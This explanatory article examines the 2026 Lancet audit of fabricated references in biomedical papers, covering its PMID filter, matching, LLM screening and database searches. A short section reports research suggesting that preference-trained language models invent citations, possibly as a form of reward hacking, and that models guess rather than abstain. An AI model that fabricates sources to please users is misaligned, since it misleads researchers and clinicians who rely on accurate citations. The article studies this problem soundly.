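# How the 2026 Lancet citation audit checked 97 million biomedical references

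## What the audit set out to measure

The 2026 *Lancet* citation audit measured how often biomedical papers cite works that do not exist. Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing and Data Science Institute, led the team of five. The medical journal *The Lancet* published their results on 7 May 2026 under the title *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers*. The team ran an automated check on 97.1 million references in papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the university's announcement, 4,046 of those references, in 2,810 papers, named works that do not exist. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to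 HealthDay (2026), a medical news service.

Topaz's co-authors were Nir Roguin, a physician at Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center; Pallavi Gupta and Zhihong Zhang of Columbia's nursing school; and Laura-Maria Peltonen, a researcher in health and social management at the University of Eastern Finland. A second announcement, from Peltonen's university, lists the piece in volume 407, issue 10541.

The audit was published as a research letter, which was peer reviewed but runs to only three pages, without the room a full article would have for a long methods section. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, incorrectly calls it a systematic review, which is a survey of all the existing studies on a question. The letter's brevity bothered some readers. Ella Flemyng, head of research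 integrity at Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". This account relies on published descriptions of the letter: the two universities' announcements, news coverage, interviews with Topaz, and later papers that describe the audit, one of them by the same five researchers and a sixth.

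### How the project began

Topaz traces the audit to a mistake in one of his own manuscripts. He routinely used AI tools to polish his papers' grammar and formatting. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that a journal questioned a reference in one of these papers a few weeks after he submitted it. The tool had inserted a source that did not exist.

In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese-language interview by 林 (2026), Topaz said that the manuscript was a commentary and that he had checked its citations himself because he knew such tools make things up, but he missed the invented one. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, he adds that the reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

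An anecdote like this shows that even a careful person can end up with an invented reference, but not how often that happens. Topaz told 林 that nobody had yet measured how many invented references end up in the published, peer-reviewed literature. By the time the letter appeared, there were counts for a few computer science venues. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) cites a check of three language-processing conferences that found nearly 300 accepted papers with at least one such reference. The biomedical literature is far larger, and doctors base decisions on it.

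The audit had to be large because invented references are rare. At the 2023 rate, a sample of 10,000 papers would contain three or four with an invented reference, far too few to reveal a trend from month to month.

### Three ways a citation can go wrong

An author who adds a reference to a paper claims that the cited work exists, that its details (title, authors, journal, year and any identifier) are correct, and that it supports the sentence that cites it. Each of these claims can be false on its own. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) propose that medical journals check the three claims separately, in that order.

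The letter, as quoted by CIDRAP, defines fabricated references as "references whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication". A reference can meet this definition even if its other details look plausible. In the worst case that Topaz's team described, a 2025 paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic, carried the names of real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024, so a reviewer skimming the list would have had little reason to question them.

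The audit's definition of "fabricated" does not require intent, although the word suggests it. A reference counts as fabricated whether the author invented the study on purpose or pasted in a chatbot's suggestion without looking it up. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the cases "are likely honest mistakes".

In a reference error, by contrast, the cited work is real, but the reference gives wrong details or the wrong identifier. For example, in a later experiment, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues asked AI systems to supply missing references (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). One system gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart, but with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. A reader could still find the study by searching for its title.

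An author can also describe a real work correctly but cite it for a claim the work does not support. In examples Jung and colleagues list, the cited article may concern a different group of patients or a different outcome, contradict the claim, or support only a weaker version of it. Finding these errors requires someone to read both papers, and software can so far do little more than suggest where to look.

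The audit counted only fabricated references. The team identified reference errors only to exclude them, and did not examine whether real works supported the claims attached to them. CIDRAP reports that the letter cites earlier reviews which found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, whereas the audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or roughly one in 24,000. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations which are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, but not wholly invented, are the "bigger and more important problem". He may well be right, but of accuracy, support for claims and existence, only existence is a yes-or-no matter that a machine can check across 97 million references.

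### The databases and identifiers

PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. Each bibliographic record in it gives a publication's title, authors, journal and year, and the library assigns each record a number, the PMID. The library also runs PubMed Central, a separate, free archive of full-text articles. All the audited papers came from the PubMed Central Open Access subset, the part of the archive whose licences allow anyone to reuse the articles and analyse them in bulk.

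A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication in any field. Publishers most often register DOIs through Crossref, an organisation that also stores the bibliographic record for each one. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of scholarly work across all disciplines, so it can help find works that a medical index leaves out. In their later experiment, Topaz and colleagues used it to recover 548 real works from outside biomedicine. Google Scholar is Google's search engine for academic writing. Niimi notes that it also covers preprints (papers posted before peer review), conference proceedings and technical reports.

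Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar together cover more than 250 million works. Their coverage of books, websites and clinical guidelines is patchy, and Jung and colleagues advise editors to have a person check any reference that a search fails to find, rather than treat the failure as proof of fabrication. This caution matters less for a reference that carries a PMID, since a work with a genuine PMID has a PubMed record by definition.

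### Where invented references come from

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that generates text. It is trained on an enormous body of writing to predict which piece of text comes next, and it can do this without looking anything up. A famous paper appears many times in the training text, in other papers' reference lists and on web pages, so the model can often reproduce its details exactly. For an obscure paper, which may appear only a handful of times, the model still produces text formatted like a reference but fills in the details with whatever is likely.

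In an example Niimi gives, GPT-4.1 responded to a request for papers on a marketing technique with a nonexistent 2010 article, listing four authors, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Some of the authors' names, the first part of the title and the journal name each match a different real publication, and the rest is made up. Niimi then had the model produce 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper. Accuracy rose with the number of times a paper had been cited, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. A hundred references from one model in one field is a small test, but the pattern fits the explanation. It also suggests why fabricated references would be likely in narrow medical specialties, where many papers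 are rarely cited.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent references instead of saying they have none because of the way developers train and grade them. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains, much as a student gains by filling in every blank on an exam. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for this effect in citations by comparing models trained only on raw text with versions trained further to give answers people like. Adding a request for citations to the prompt sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the further-trained versions but not in the raw ones; the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. On whether the reward is the cause, Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", since a model that merely follows instructions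 might behave the same way. The finding bears on ordinary use because, as Topaz told CBS News, invented references typically slip in when an author writes down a statement and asks the AI for a citation to support it.

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Of about 24,500 responses, 55.4% named a work that the researchers could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. A model that can search a database while it writes may do much better, so these rates don't show how often a researcher using a current tool would get a fake reference. They are an even weaker guide to the share of published references that are fake, because authors and editors remove some before publication. When the models did name a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its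 authors correctly only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, they usually kept the real first author and invented the others. The audit would not count such a reference among its 4,046, because the title belongs to a real publication.

Fake references may come from paper mills as well as LLMs. A paper mill is a business that produces fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts and sells them, or sells places on the author list. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* cites estimates that between 1.5% and 5% of the world's scientific literature comes from paper mills. A mill benefits from padding a manuscript with convincing references and has little reason to check them. It can also use an LLM to write the manuscript, so both may be involved in the same fake reference. The letter lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless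 use of AI as possible origins, but the audit could not distinguish between them for any single reference.

### The method in outline

The team extracted the references from the full text of each paper and kept those that carried a PMID. According to CIDRAP, the system then fetched the bibliographic record for each PMID and scored how closely its text, such as the title, matched the reference in the citing paper. Filters removed false alarms from the mismatches, including a step in which an LLM set aside harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. The system searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them and, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), as a reference error if its title appeared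 under a different identifier. Human reviewers checked the results, and the team put the system's precision, the share of references it called fabricated that really were, at 91%. The 97.1 million "verified" references mentioned in descriptions of the letter are all those the system checked, including the 4,046 counted as fabricated.

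## Which papers and references were checked

The team took 2,471,758 papers, dated from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, from the PubMed Central Open Access subset. Its software extracted 125,615,773 structured references from their full text. According to HealthDay, 97.1 million of those references carried a PMID, and the system checked only these, leaving 28.5 million (23%) unchecked. The average paper listed about 51 references, of which the system checked about 39.

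The open-access subset held 2.4 million articles in May 2019, as Hsiao and Torvik report in *OpCitance* (2023), so the audit covers slightly more papers from three years than the subset had gathered in its entire history up to then. Hsiao and Torvik turned the 2019 files into a dataset of 137 million citations, and several of their counts help to interpret the audit's. Among the articles in their dataset published since 2000, 95% had between 5 and 122 references, a range that an average of 51 does not show. A long review has many more places for a fabricated reference than a short letter does.

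The audit's final period, 1 January to 18 February 2026, is probably missing some papers, because some journals release papers to the archive months after publication. Hsiao and Torvik suspected that such delays explained an apparent drop in the last year of their data. If the slower journals have unusually many or few fabricated references, the early 2026 rate will shift somewhat as their papers arrive.

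### How the archive stores a reference

The archive keeps the full text of each paper as XML, a format that tags the parts of a document so that software can find them. Publishers submit papers in more than 40 varieties of such markup, and the archive converts them all to a common one, according to the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI, 2013), the branch of the library that runs the archive.

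In a paper on public citation data, Hutchins, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The NIH Open Citation Collection*, cite a short article from *Nature*. Tagged in the archive's format, with a few details left out, that reference looks like this:

```
<ref id="ref6">
  <element-citation publication-type="journal">
    <name><surname>Shotton</surname><given-names>D</given-names></name>
    <year>2018</year>
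    <article-title>Funders should mandate open citations</article-title>
    <source>Nature</source>
    <volume>553</volume>
    <fpage>129</fpage>
    <pub-id pub-id-type="doi">10.1038/d41586-018-00104-7</pub-id>
    <pub-id pub-id-type="pmid">32094762</pub-id>
  </element-citation>
</ref>
```

The `article-title` tag holds the claimed title, which determines whether a reference counts as fabricated in the audit. The `source` tag holds the journal's name, and `fpage` holds the first page. Each `pub-id` tag holds an identifier and its type, so a program can find the references with a PMID by looking for the type `pmid`, as Hsiao and Torvik did. The published accounts of the audit do not give its exact extraction rules.

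They do not define "structured" either. *Two Citation Styles*, the National Library of Medicine's guide to tagging references, allows publishers to put a whole reference inside a single tag as plain text, although the library advises against it. If the team skipped such references, the starting count of 125.6 million left some out.

### References without a PMID

Many references lack a PMID because PubMed has no record of the work. Most of the non-journal items in reference lists are books. PubMed does not index books, according to Inera, a company that makes reference software for publishers, though a few get in when publishers wrongly deposit them as journal content. Websites, theses and government reports usually have no PMID, and neither do most papers in fields far from biomedicine, such as computer science.

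References to ordinary medical articles can lack a PMID too. Hsiao and Torvik ran the text of the references behind 135 million citations through their own matching program, which searches PubMed and several other databases. About 24% of the citations had no PMID in the XML, but the program found a PubMed record for roughly a quarter of those. If that proportion held for the audit, between 7 and 8 million of the excluded references would point to PubMed articles even though their PMIDs were missing from the XML. This estimate is rough because the data date from 2019 and count a reference again each time the text cites it.

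Accounts of the audit differ on which identifiers a reference needed to be included. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the 97.1 million as references with "a DOI or PubMed ID". HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only the PubMed ID, and Practical Neurology lists the exclusion of references without one among the audit's limitations. The audit would have checked a fabricated reference with a made-up DOI and no PubMed ID only if Badalova and Mayr's description is correct.

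The audit seems to have kept only references with a PMID. It kept 77% of its references, and Hsiao and Torvik found a PMID on 76% of the citations they checked. If a DOI had been enough, the audit would presumably have kept more, because many works outside PubMed have one.

### How a nonexistent paper gets a PubMed number

The audit checked only references with a PMID, so all 4,046 fabricated references must have had one. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record and therefore no PMID, so a person or a program must have attached a number that belongs to another paper or to none.

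The PMID in a fabricated reference may have come from the LLM that invented the reference. A model can write a PMID as easily as a page number, and in a later experiment by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave a heart study the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. PMIDs are whole numbers, and *uCite*, a dataset that merges nine public collections of PubMed citations, includes details of 29.2 million records. With so many PMIDs in use, a made-up number of the right length can easily match a real paper about something else.

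A commenter on the Retraction Watch article doubted that this was the usual route because, as far as they knew, few journals require authors to supply PMIDs. The commenter suggested that software at the publisher or the archive had "force-matched" many of the fabricated references, giving each the PMID of a similar real paper.

The library's documentation supports part of this hypothesis. NCBI (2002) described the archive's procedure in the first edition of its handbook. When the software converted a new paper, it collected five details from each journal reference: the journal's name, the year, the volume, the first page and an author's name. The cited article's title was not among them. The software sent these details to a PubMed tool called the Citation Matcher and saved any PMID that came back. Later, as the paper entered the database, the software looked up any PMIDs that were still missing.

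One of the handbook's sample queries gives the journal *EMBO J*, the year 2000, volume 19, page 3475 and the author Osaka F, and the tool returned the PMID 10880460. If an LLM invented a title and put those five details after it, the archive's software would send the same query and get the same PMID. The XML would then contain an invented title beside the PMID of a real paper, which is the kind of mismatch the audit looked for.

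NCBI marks the handbook as historical, so the procedure may have changed since, though there are signs that it continued. In a later notice in the library's technical bulletin about a rebuilt version of the matching tool for large batches, Chan lists the same five details as input, again without a title. In 2019, Hutchins and colleagues confirmed that the library still matched references in the archive to PubMed records and distributed the results in, among other places, the full-text XML files from which the audit took its references.

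A fabricated reference would seldom get all five details right by accident, so the result depends heavily on what the matcher does when the details almost match. The evidence counts somewhat against the reader's suggestion. In the handbook's sample of five queries, one returned no PMID. When the library began to display these links in PubMed, Sequeira explained in *References for Articles Archived in PubMed Central can be Displayed in PubMed* (2005) that the list might leave out references cited too poorly to match accurately. A tool that returns nothing when the details don't fit would leave most invented references without a PMID.

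Publishers' software may be less strict. Inera's Edifix uses what the company calls "fuzzy matching" to compare some or all of a reference's details, including the title, with PubMed records. Inera's eXtyles sends every journal reference in a manuscript to PubMed's batch checker, according to the company's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction*. Depending on the settings, eXtyles either warns of a discrepancy or merges PubMed's details into the reference. In an example from Inera, it corrects a spelling error in a title.

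Correction of this kind could hide a fabricated reference. If a program linked the reference to the wrong record and then replaced the invented title with the real one, the published list would contain a genuine paper that the author never meant to cite, and the audit would find nothing wrong with it. None of these sources shows that this has happened, but the possibility makes a clean match weaker evidence about the original manuscript than about the published paper.

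Wrong PMIDs are common enough to account for all the fabricated references the audit found. Where the XML gave a PMID, the result from Hsiao and Torvik's program differed from it in about 4 cases in 1,000. Usually the program found a different record, and sometimes it found none. The program also makes mistakes, so some of the disputed PMIDs were surely right. At the same rate, the audit's 97.1 million references would include nearly 390,000 doubtful PMIDs, close to a hundred times the 4,046 references it counted as fabricated. Most of the doubtful PMIDs would be attached to references to real papers, which is why the audit needed a separate category for reference errors.

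The urology paper with 18 fabricated references is harder to explain by chance. If the system found all 18, each of them carried a PMID. A matcher that requires five correct details is unlikely to produce 18 accidental matches in one list. More plausibly, an LLM wrote the PMIDs along with the references, or a publisher's program attached the nearest record it could find. The published accounts do not give the origin of the 18 PMIDs or confirm that the automated check alone found every fabricated reference.

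Comparing each reference with the paper its PMID leads to should make it possible to tell these explanations apart. A PMID attached by matching software ought to lead to a paper with the same journal, year or author as the reference, whereas one made up by an LLM would usually lead to something unrelated. The audit's system fetched the PubMed record for each reference, so the team could make this comparison, but the published accounts do not include one. Until someone makes it, force-matching remains a plausible hypothesis about the 4,046 references. We know only that software adds PMIDs to reference lists, and that the archive's own procedure, at least as NCBI described it in 2002, did so without checking titles.

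If the reader is right, some of the fabricated references may be based on real papers. A reference with the correct journal, year, volume, page and author, but a title that nobody ever published, could be an LLM's garbled version of the paper whose number it carries. The audit would still count it as fabricated, because its definition depends on the title alone.

### Fabricated references that the filter removes

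A fabricated reference should usually have no PMID, however PMIDs were added. A matching program that works properly finds nothing for a paper that doesn't exist, and most authors don't type in PMIDs themselves. The audit could therefore find only fabricated references that had somehow acquired a PMID. The rest were among the 28.5 million references it never examined.

Among the references the system checked, about one in 24,000 was fabricated. At the same rate, the excluded references would contain about 1,200 more. The real number is probably much larger, because invented references usually lack the PMID that most real medical articles have, so the filter is more likely to exclude them.

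How much larger the total is depends on the share of fabricated references that end up with a PMID, which no published account gives. As an illustration, if the share were one in two and the audit caught every fabricated reference that passed the filter, the 2.5 million papers would contain about 8,000 fabricated references. If the share were one in ten, they would contain about 40,000. The team's validation doesn't settle the total because it did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the method finds. Badalova and Mayr note that a rival audit by Zhao and colleagues, which searched for titles instead of starting from identifiers, produced a far higher estimate for PubMed Central.

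The reader who proposed force-matching also thought the PMID filter might discard the crudest fakes. They had found a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine references that looked invented. One credited "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", English placeholder names for an unknown person, and the other eight had similar pairs of common names. All nine had plausible DOIs that led nowhere. The reader then searched for other references that paired Doe with Smith and found more than 300 further suspicious articles, though no check of those results has been published. A PMID filter would tend to discard references like these, because they have no real author or identifier to match.

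The filter distorts the total more than the trend. If one in ten fabricated references had a PMID throughout the period, the audit would miss nine-tenths of them every year but still measure the rate of increase correctly. But the count could rise without any increase in fabrication if that share changed, for instance because authors started pasting in references from tools that supply PMIDs, or because a large publisher switched to looser matching software.

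The share of affected papers rose roughly tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. A rise in the share of fabricated references with a PMID could explain part of this increase. To explain all of it, that share would also have had to grow about tenfold, which is impossible if it was already above 10% in 2023. The published accounts do not give the proportion of all references with a PMID for each year. That proportion would be a useful first check, since a sudden jump would suggest that matching practices had changed.

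### Papers outside the open-access subset

The audit also left out every paper outside the open-access subset. Many publishers let PubMed Central show their articles for free but keep the standard copyright, so the subset excludes those articles. Hsiao and Torvik estimated that the subset made up about 41% of the archive's articles published from 1979 to May 2019. The share rose from 3% of articles published in 1997 to 64% of those published in 2018. The published accounts of the audit do not give the share for 2023 to 2026.

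Coverage varies widely between journals. *PNAS*, a large American science journal, had 120,232 articles in the archive by the end of May 2019, but only 1,840 of them were in Hsiao and Torvik's open-access dataset. They note that most articles in *Science*, *Nature* and the *BMJ* also lacked the necessary licence. Papers that appear only behind a publisher's paywall are not in PubMed Central, even if PubMed lists them. The audit therefore could not include the materials science paper with the Doe and Smith reference, and that paper's journal is not in PubMed either.

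The audit examined only open-access articles, and it's hard to say which way this skews the results. Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabricated references were concentrated "disproportionately among large open access journals and publishers", which he connected with paper mills and weaker peer review. If subscription journals check references more carefully, the rate across all biomedical papers would be lower than the audit's. But another commenter on the article pointed out that Topaz's finding is unsurprising given which articles the team examined. The data can show that some open-access publishers have higher rates of fabricated references than others, but not that open-access journals as a group do worse than subscription journals.

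The figure of one in 277 applies to papers in the open-access subset from the first seven weeks of 2026, and within those papers only to references that carried a PMID. Some headlines applied it to papers the team had not examined. ThePrint extended it to "biomedical papers worldwide", and Retraction Watch to "PubMed-indexed papers".

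## How references were matched and sorted

The team's software ran the 97.1 million references with a PMID through a fixed sequence of checks, which CIDRAP describes most fully. A reference left the process as soon as it matched its bibliographic record or a later filter cleared it. Later steps could therefore clear a real reference that had been wrongly held back, but they could not catch a fabricated one that had already been cleared.

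Two made-up references can show what each step does. They are illustrations, not cases from the audit.

| Illustration | Title in the reference | Title of the paper with that PMID |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened title | Early mobilisation after hip fracture surgery | Early mobilisation after hip fracture surgery in older adults: a randomised controlled trial |
| Nonexistent title | Evening music therapy and delirium after hip fracture surgery: a multicentre trial | Migraine |

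In the first, the author cites a real trial and gives the right PMID but leaves off the second half of the title. In the second, nobody ever ran the music trial, and the PMID belongs to a short overview of migraine.

### Fetching the record

The system first retrieved the record for each claimed identifier from PubMed and Crossref. A PubMed record usually lists the article's DOI, so a program can use a PMID to find the Crossref record for the same paper. Having both records helps when one contains a typing error or lacks a subtitle.

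The published accounts do not explain how the system combined the two records, or what it did when a reference's PMID and DOI led to different papers. If an author gave the correct DOI and the publisher's software then added a wrong PMID, a system that accepts a match with either record would clear the reference, while one that requires a match with both would flag it.

Databases also contain mistakes. In *Academic impact and research data utilisation of the clinical practice research datalink*, researchers searched two large indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, for 3,779 papers that used a British database of patient records. They had to discard 21 wrong papers from the Scopus results and 10 from the Web of Science results. The indexes had, for example, attached a PMID to the wrong paper or given several papers the same DOI. The researchers also corrected misspelled titles. PubMed and Crossref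 may well be more accurate, but if even one record in 10,000 had such an error, about 9,700 of the audit's references could look wrong through no fault of the citing author.

A lookup can also fail because a server doesn't respond. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five LLMs' answers to orthodontic questions, counts these failures separately. It classes a citation as "non-retrievable" only if every applicable search finished and found nothing, and as "not assessed" if the request itself failed. Some of the *Lancet* audit's 97.1 million lookups must have failed this way, but the accounts of the audit do not say whether the team repeated them. They also do not say how the system treated a PMID with no record.

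In their later experiment, Topaz and colleagues described what the audit found as invented titles and author names with identifiers that "resolve to unrelated papers". So the typical PMID was real but belonged to a different paper, as in the migraine example. This is evidence against force-matching as the usual source of the PMIDs, but it is weak because the researchers give no count and "unrelated" may mean little more than that the titles differed.

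### Scoring the match

The system then used text similarity to compare the record with the details in the citing paper. None of the published accounts gives the similarity measure or the cut-off below which a reference counted as a mismatch. The two universities' announcements mention only an automated system that uses AI.

One common measure is the edit-distance ratio. The edit distance between two strings *a* and *b*, written d(*a*, *b*), is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer string, and subtracting the result from 1, gives a score between 0 and 1:

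similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − d(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the two strings in characters. "Gout" becomes "goat" with one replacement, so the distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Identical strings score 1. Programs usually convert both titles to lower case and remove the punctuation first, so that differences in capitalization or punctuation don't affect the score.

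After that clean-up, the shortened title in the first example has 45 characters and the full title has 91. Adding the missing 46 characters turns one into the other, so the similarity is 1 − 46/91, or 0.49. In the second example, the reference's title has 81 characters and "migraine" has eight. Those eight letters occur in the right order within the longer title, so the distance is 73 and the similarity is 1 − 73/81, or 0.10. A longer unrelated title would share more letters by chance and score higher.

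Any sensible cut-off would flag the music trial. But most would also flag the shortened title, even though the author cited a real paper and gave its correct number.

The score also depends on the measure. For their later experiment, Topaz and colleagues used SequenceMatcher, a Python tool that doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of both titles. The shortened title scores 90/136, or 0.66, which is below their cut-off of 0.90. In the same experiment, they compared the titles that models supplied for certain passages with the fabricated titles printed there, and the average similarity was 0.34. A shortened version of a real title can therefore score about midway between a different title and an accepted match.

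Lowering the cut-off enough to accept such abbreviations would also accept titles that belong to no paper. Even a cut-off of 0.90 can accept a false title. If a fabricated reference copied the full title of the hip trial but replaced "hip" with "knee", the edit distance would be 4 and the edit-distance ratio 0.96. A program would accept it as the hip trial, and no later step would check it again.

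Some real references fail at any cut-off. PubMed lists non-English articles under an English translation of the title, so a reference that gives an article's original German title, for example, looks like a complete mismatch.

The system may have compared more than titles. CIDRAP says it compared "claimed metadata", which could include the authors, journal and year. These details would raise the score of the shortened reference, because the author got them right. They would also raise the score of a fabricated reference if matching software had chosen its PMID by journal, year, page and author. If the score were a plain average of those four details and the title, four perfect matches and a title similarity of 0.3 would give 0.86, high enough to pass a cut-off of 0.8. The problem would shrink or disappear if the team gave the title more weight or scored it separately.

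All of this depends on the software reading the title correctly. A publisher's program may run the journal's name into the title or put half the title under the wrong tag. Some journals leave article titles out of their reference lists, so the software has no title to compare.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, give an idea of how much such faults can matter. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in a combined index of two scholarly databases, and 4.9% had no match at first. When they checked the failures by hand, they found that real sources were most often missed because the title was badly parsed or the source wasn't academic. Removing entries that were unlikely to be academic references cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracting the remaining titles again cut it to 1.54%.

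The *Lancet* audit probably had fewer of these problems. It worked from publishers' XML, while Zhao and colleagues had to recover some reference lists from PDFs. The audit's PMID filter had also already removed most websites and reports. But with so many references, even a small share of parsing errors would produce many mismatches.

### Filters and the language-model screen

Topaz said that false alarms were the team's hardest technical problem, because even a very low error rate produces many of them at this scale. If the comparison wrongly flagged one real reference in 1,000, it would produce about 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every reference the audit eventually counted as fabricated. He said the team had to distinguish fabrication from honest mistakes and from ordinary habits such as shortening a title.

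CIDRAP reports that the flagged references went through a sequence of filters, but the published accounts do not list the rules. One obvious rule would check whether the shorter title appears word for word inside the longer one. It would clear the shortened reference, whose 45 characters exactly match the start of the full title, and leave the music trial flagged. But it could also clear a fabricated reference. If an LLM invented a paper called "Hip fracture surgery" and gave it the mobilisation trial's PMID, the rule would treat the invented title as an abbreviation of the trial's title.

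Fixed rules like these can't cover every way people rewrite titles. An author might write "Early mobilization post hip fracture (RCT)", with American spelling, a different preposition and an abbreviation for "randomised controlled trial". The edit-distance ratio is low and neither title contains the other, but anyone who reads medical English can see the likely connection. An LLM can often make that connection too, and can match a German title to its English translation. According to Retraction Watch, the team used AI to separate fabrications from "formatting discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles".

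The accounts do not name the model that screened the references, give its instructions, or specify whether it saw only the two titles or also the authors, journals and years. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team used Claude, an LLM from Anthropic, for code development and grammar checking, but does not say that Claude screened the references.

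It is also unclear whether the LLM step came before or after the automated filtering. Topaz described it to 林 as a preliminary screen, but Badalova and Mayr list it after the filtering. If the LLM step came first, the model had to process far more references, including ones that a simple rule could have settled.

Mistaking a fabricated title for a paraphrase matters more than the opposite mistake, because the reference then drops out and the audit misses it. For example, a reference might have the fabricated title "Early walking after hip fracture repair in the elderly" and a PMID that leads to the mobilisation trial. A careful person couldn't tell from the titles alone whether this was a loose paraphrase of the real title or the name of a study that nobody did.

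If the model wrongly holds back a real reference, the database search may still find the paper. This would be easy with the shortened title, because a search engine can find a paper from half its title. A thorough paraphrase is harder to match. If an author meant the mobilisation trial but wrote "Early walking after hip fracture repair in the elderly" from memory, a title search would find no paper of that name, and the audit could count the reference as fabricated. The audit's definition doesn't specify how much a title can differ from the original and still correspond to a real publication.

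Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that confidence in the findings depends less on the headline number than on how the team designed and validated the AI system and corrected its errors. In the later experiment, Topaz's team sorted the models' answers with a fixed program instead of an LLM, and people reviewed every title that came close to a real one. The review was manageable because there were only about 24,500 answers in total. The researchers don't explain why they left the LLM out, but doing so meant that no LLM judged the output of other LLMs.

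### Searching the four databases

Zhao and colleagues searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the references that remained after filtering. CIDRAP describes the steps in this order. Some descriptions, including ThePrint's, could suggest that the team searched all four for each of the 97.1 million references, which is much less likely. Google has no official service that lets programs query Scholar in bulk. The team used another company's service, and only for references that they had failed to match elsewhere.

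This search uses the claimed title instead of relying on the PMID. It finds nothing for the music trial. The shortened reference isn't searched because a filter has already cleared it. If it too had the migraine paper's PMID, the comparison would fail, and no filter would clear it, because a title about hip fractures is not an abbreviation of "Migraine". The title search would then find the mobilisation trial under its own PMID.

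A program still has to decide whether a search result is the paper it was looking for, because search engines generally return the closest match they have. *A dataset of scientific citations in U.S. patent Office Actions* describes a project that looked up citations from US patent examiners' letters in OpenAlex, then searched Crossref for those it could not match. The researchers warn that Crossref may return a real DOI for a different work. They checked 100 of the recovered citations by hand, and 99 were correct.

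That is reassuring about real works, which made up nearly all of the sample. When a work doesn't exist, however, every result is wrong, and the program needs a cut-off to reject them all. The problem with hips and knees arises here too, because a fabricated title that differs from a real one by a single word may count as found. The accounts do not give the cut-off for this step either.

The opposite error occurs when a real work is missing from all four databases. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) notes that automated checkers can give a real but poorly indexed reference the same score as a fabricated one. A correct PMID protects against this because it leads straight to the work's PubMed record, but most references with a correct PMID have already left the process by this stage. The remaining references mainly have PMIDs that seem to be wrong, so they lack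 this protection.

For example, an author might cite a conference abstract that no database lists, and the publisher's software might attach the PMID of a similar paper. The audit would then count this real abstract as fabricated. Both problems are uncommon, but the audit's references included an estimated 390,000 doubtful PMIDs. If just 1% of these were attached to references to real works missing from all four databases, the audit would have wrongly counted about 3,900 references as fabricated, almost as many as its whole count. The team's measured precision of 91% suggests that the true number of such errors was far lower.

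Automated reference checkers often flag correct references, so a raw list of mismatches needs a lot of filtering. Badalova and Mayr tried five checkers on 104 references from three documents, 71 of them correct and 33 with problems. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 correct ones. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 problems but also flagged 36 correct references. Badalova and Mayr blame bad extraction from PDFs, incomplete database coverage and limits on automated queries, among other things. The tools look for wrong details as well as missing works, so these figures don't measure how often they mistake real works for fabricated ones.

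A commenter on the Retraction Watch article clicked the Google Scholar links that the journal's website provides for the *Lancet* letter's ten references, and two of them returned no matching articles. The links may have contained badly formed queries, but a program that relied only on the empty results would have marked both references as missing from Scholar.

Google Scholar can also list works that don't exist, because it includes entries taken only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues looked for such entries that matched no real publication and found that their rate had risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. If a program accepts any Scholar entry as proof that a work exists, a fabricated reference can pass because another paper cites the same title. One citing paper may be enough to create an entry, so the entry could even come from the paper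 being audited.

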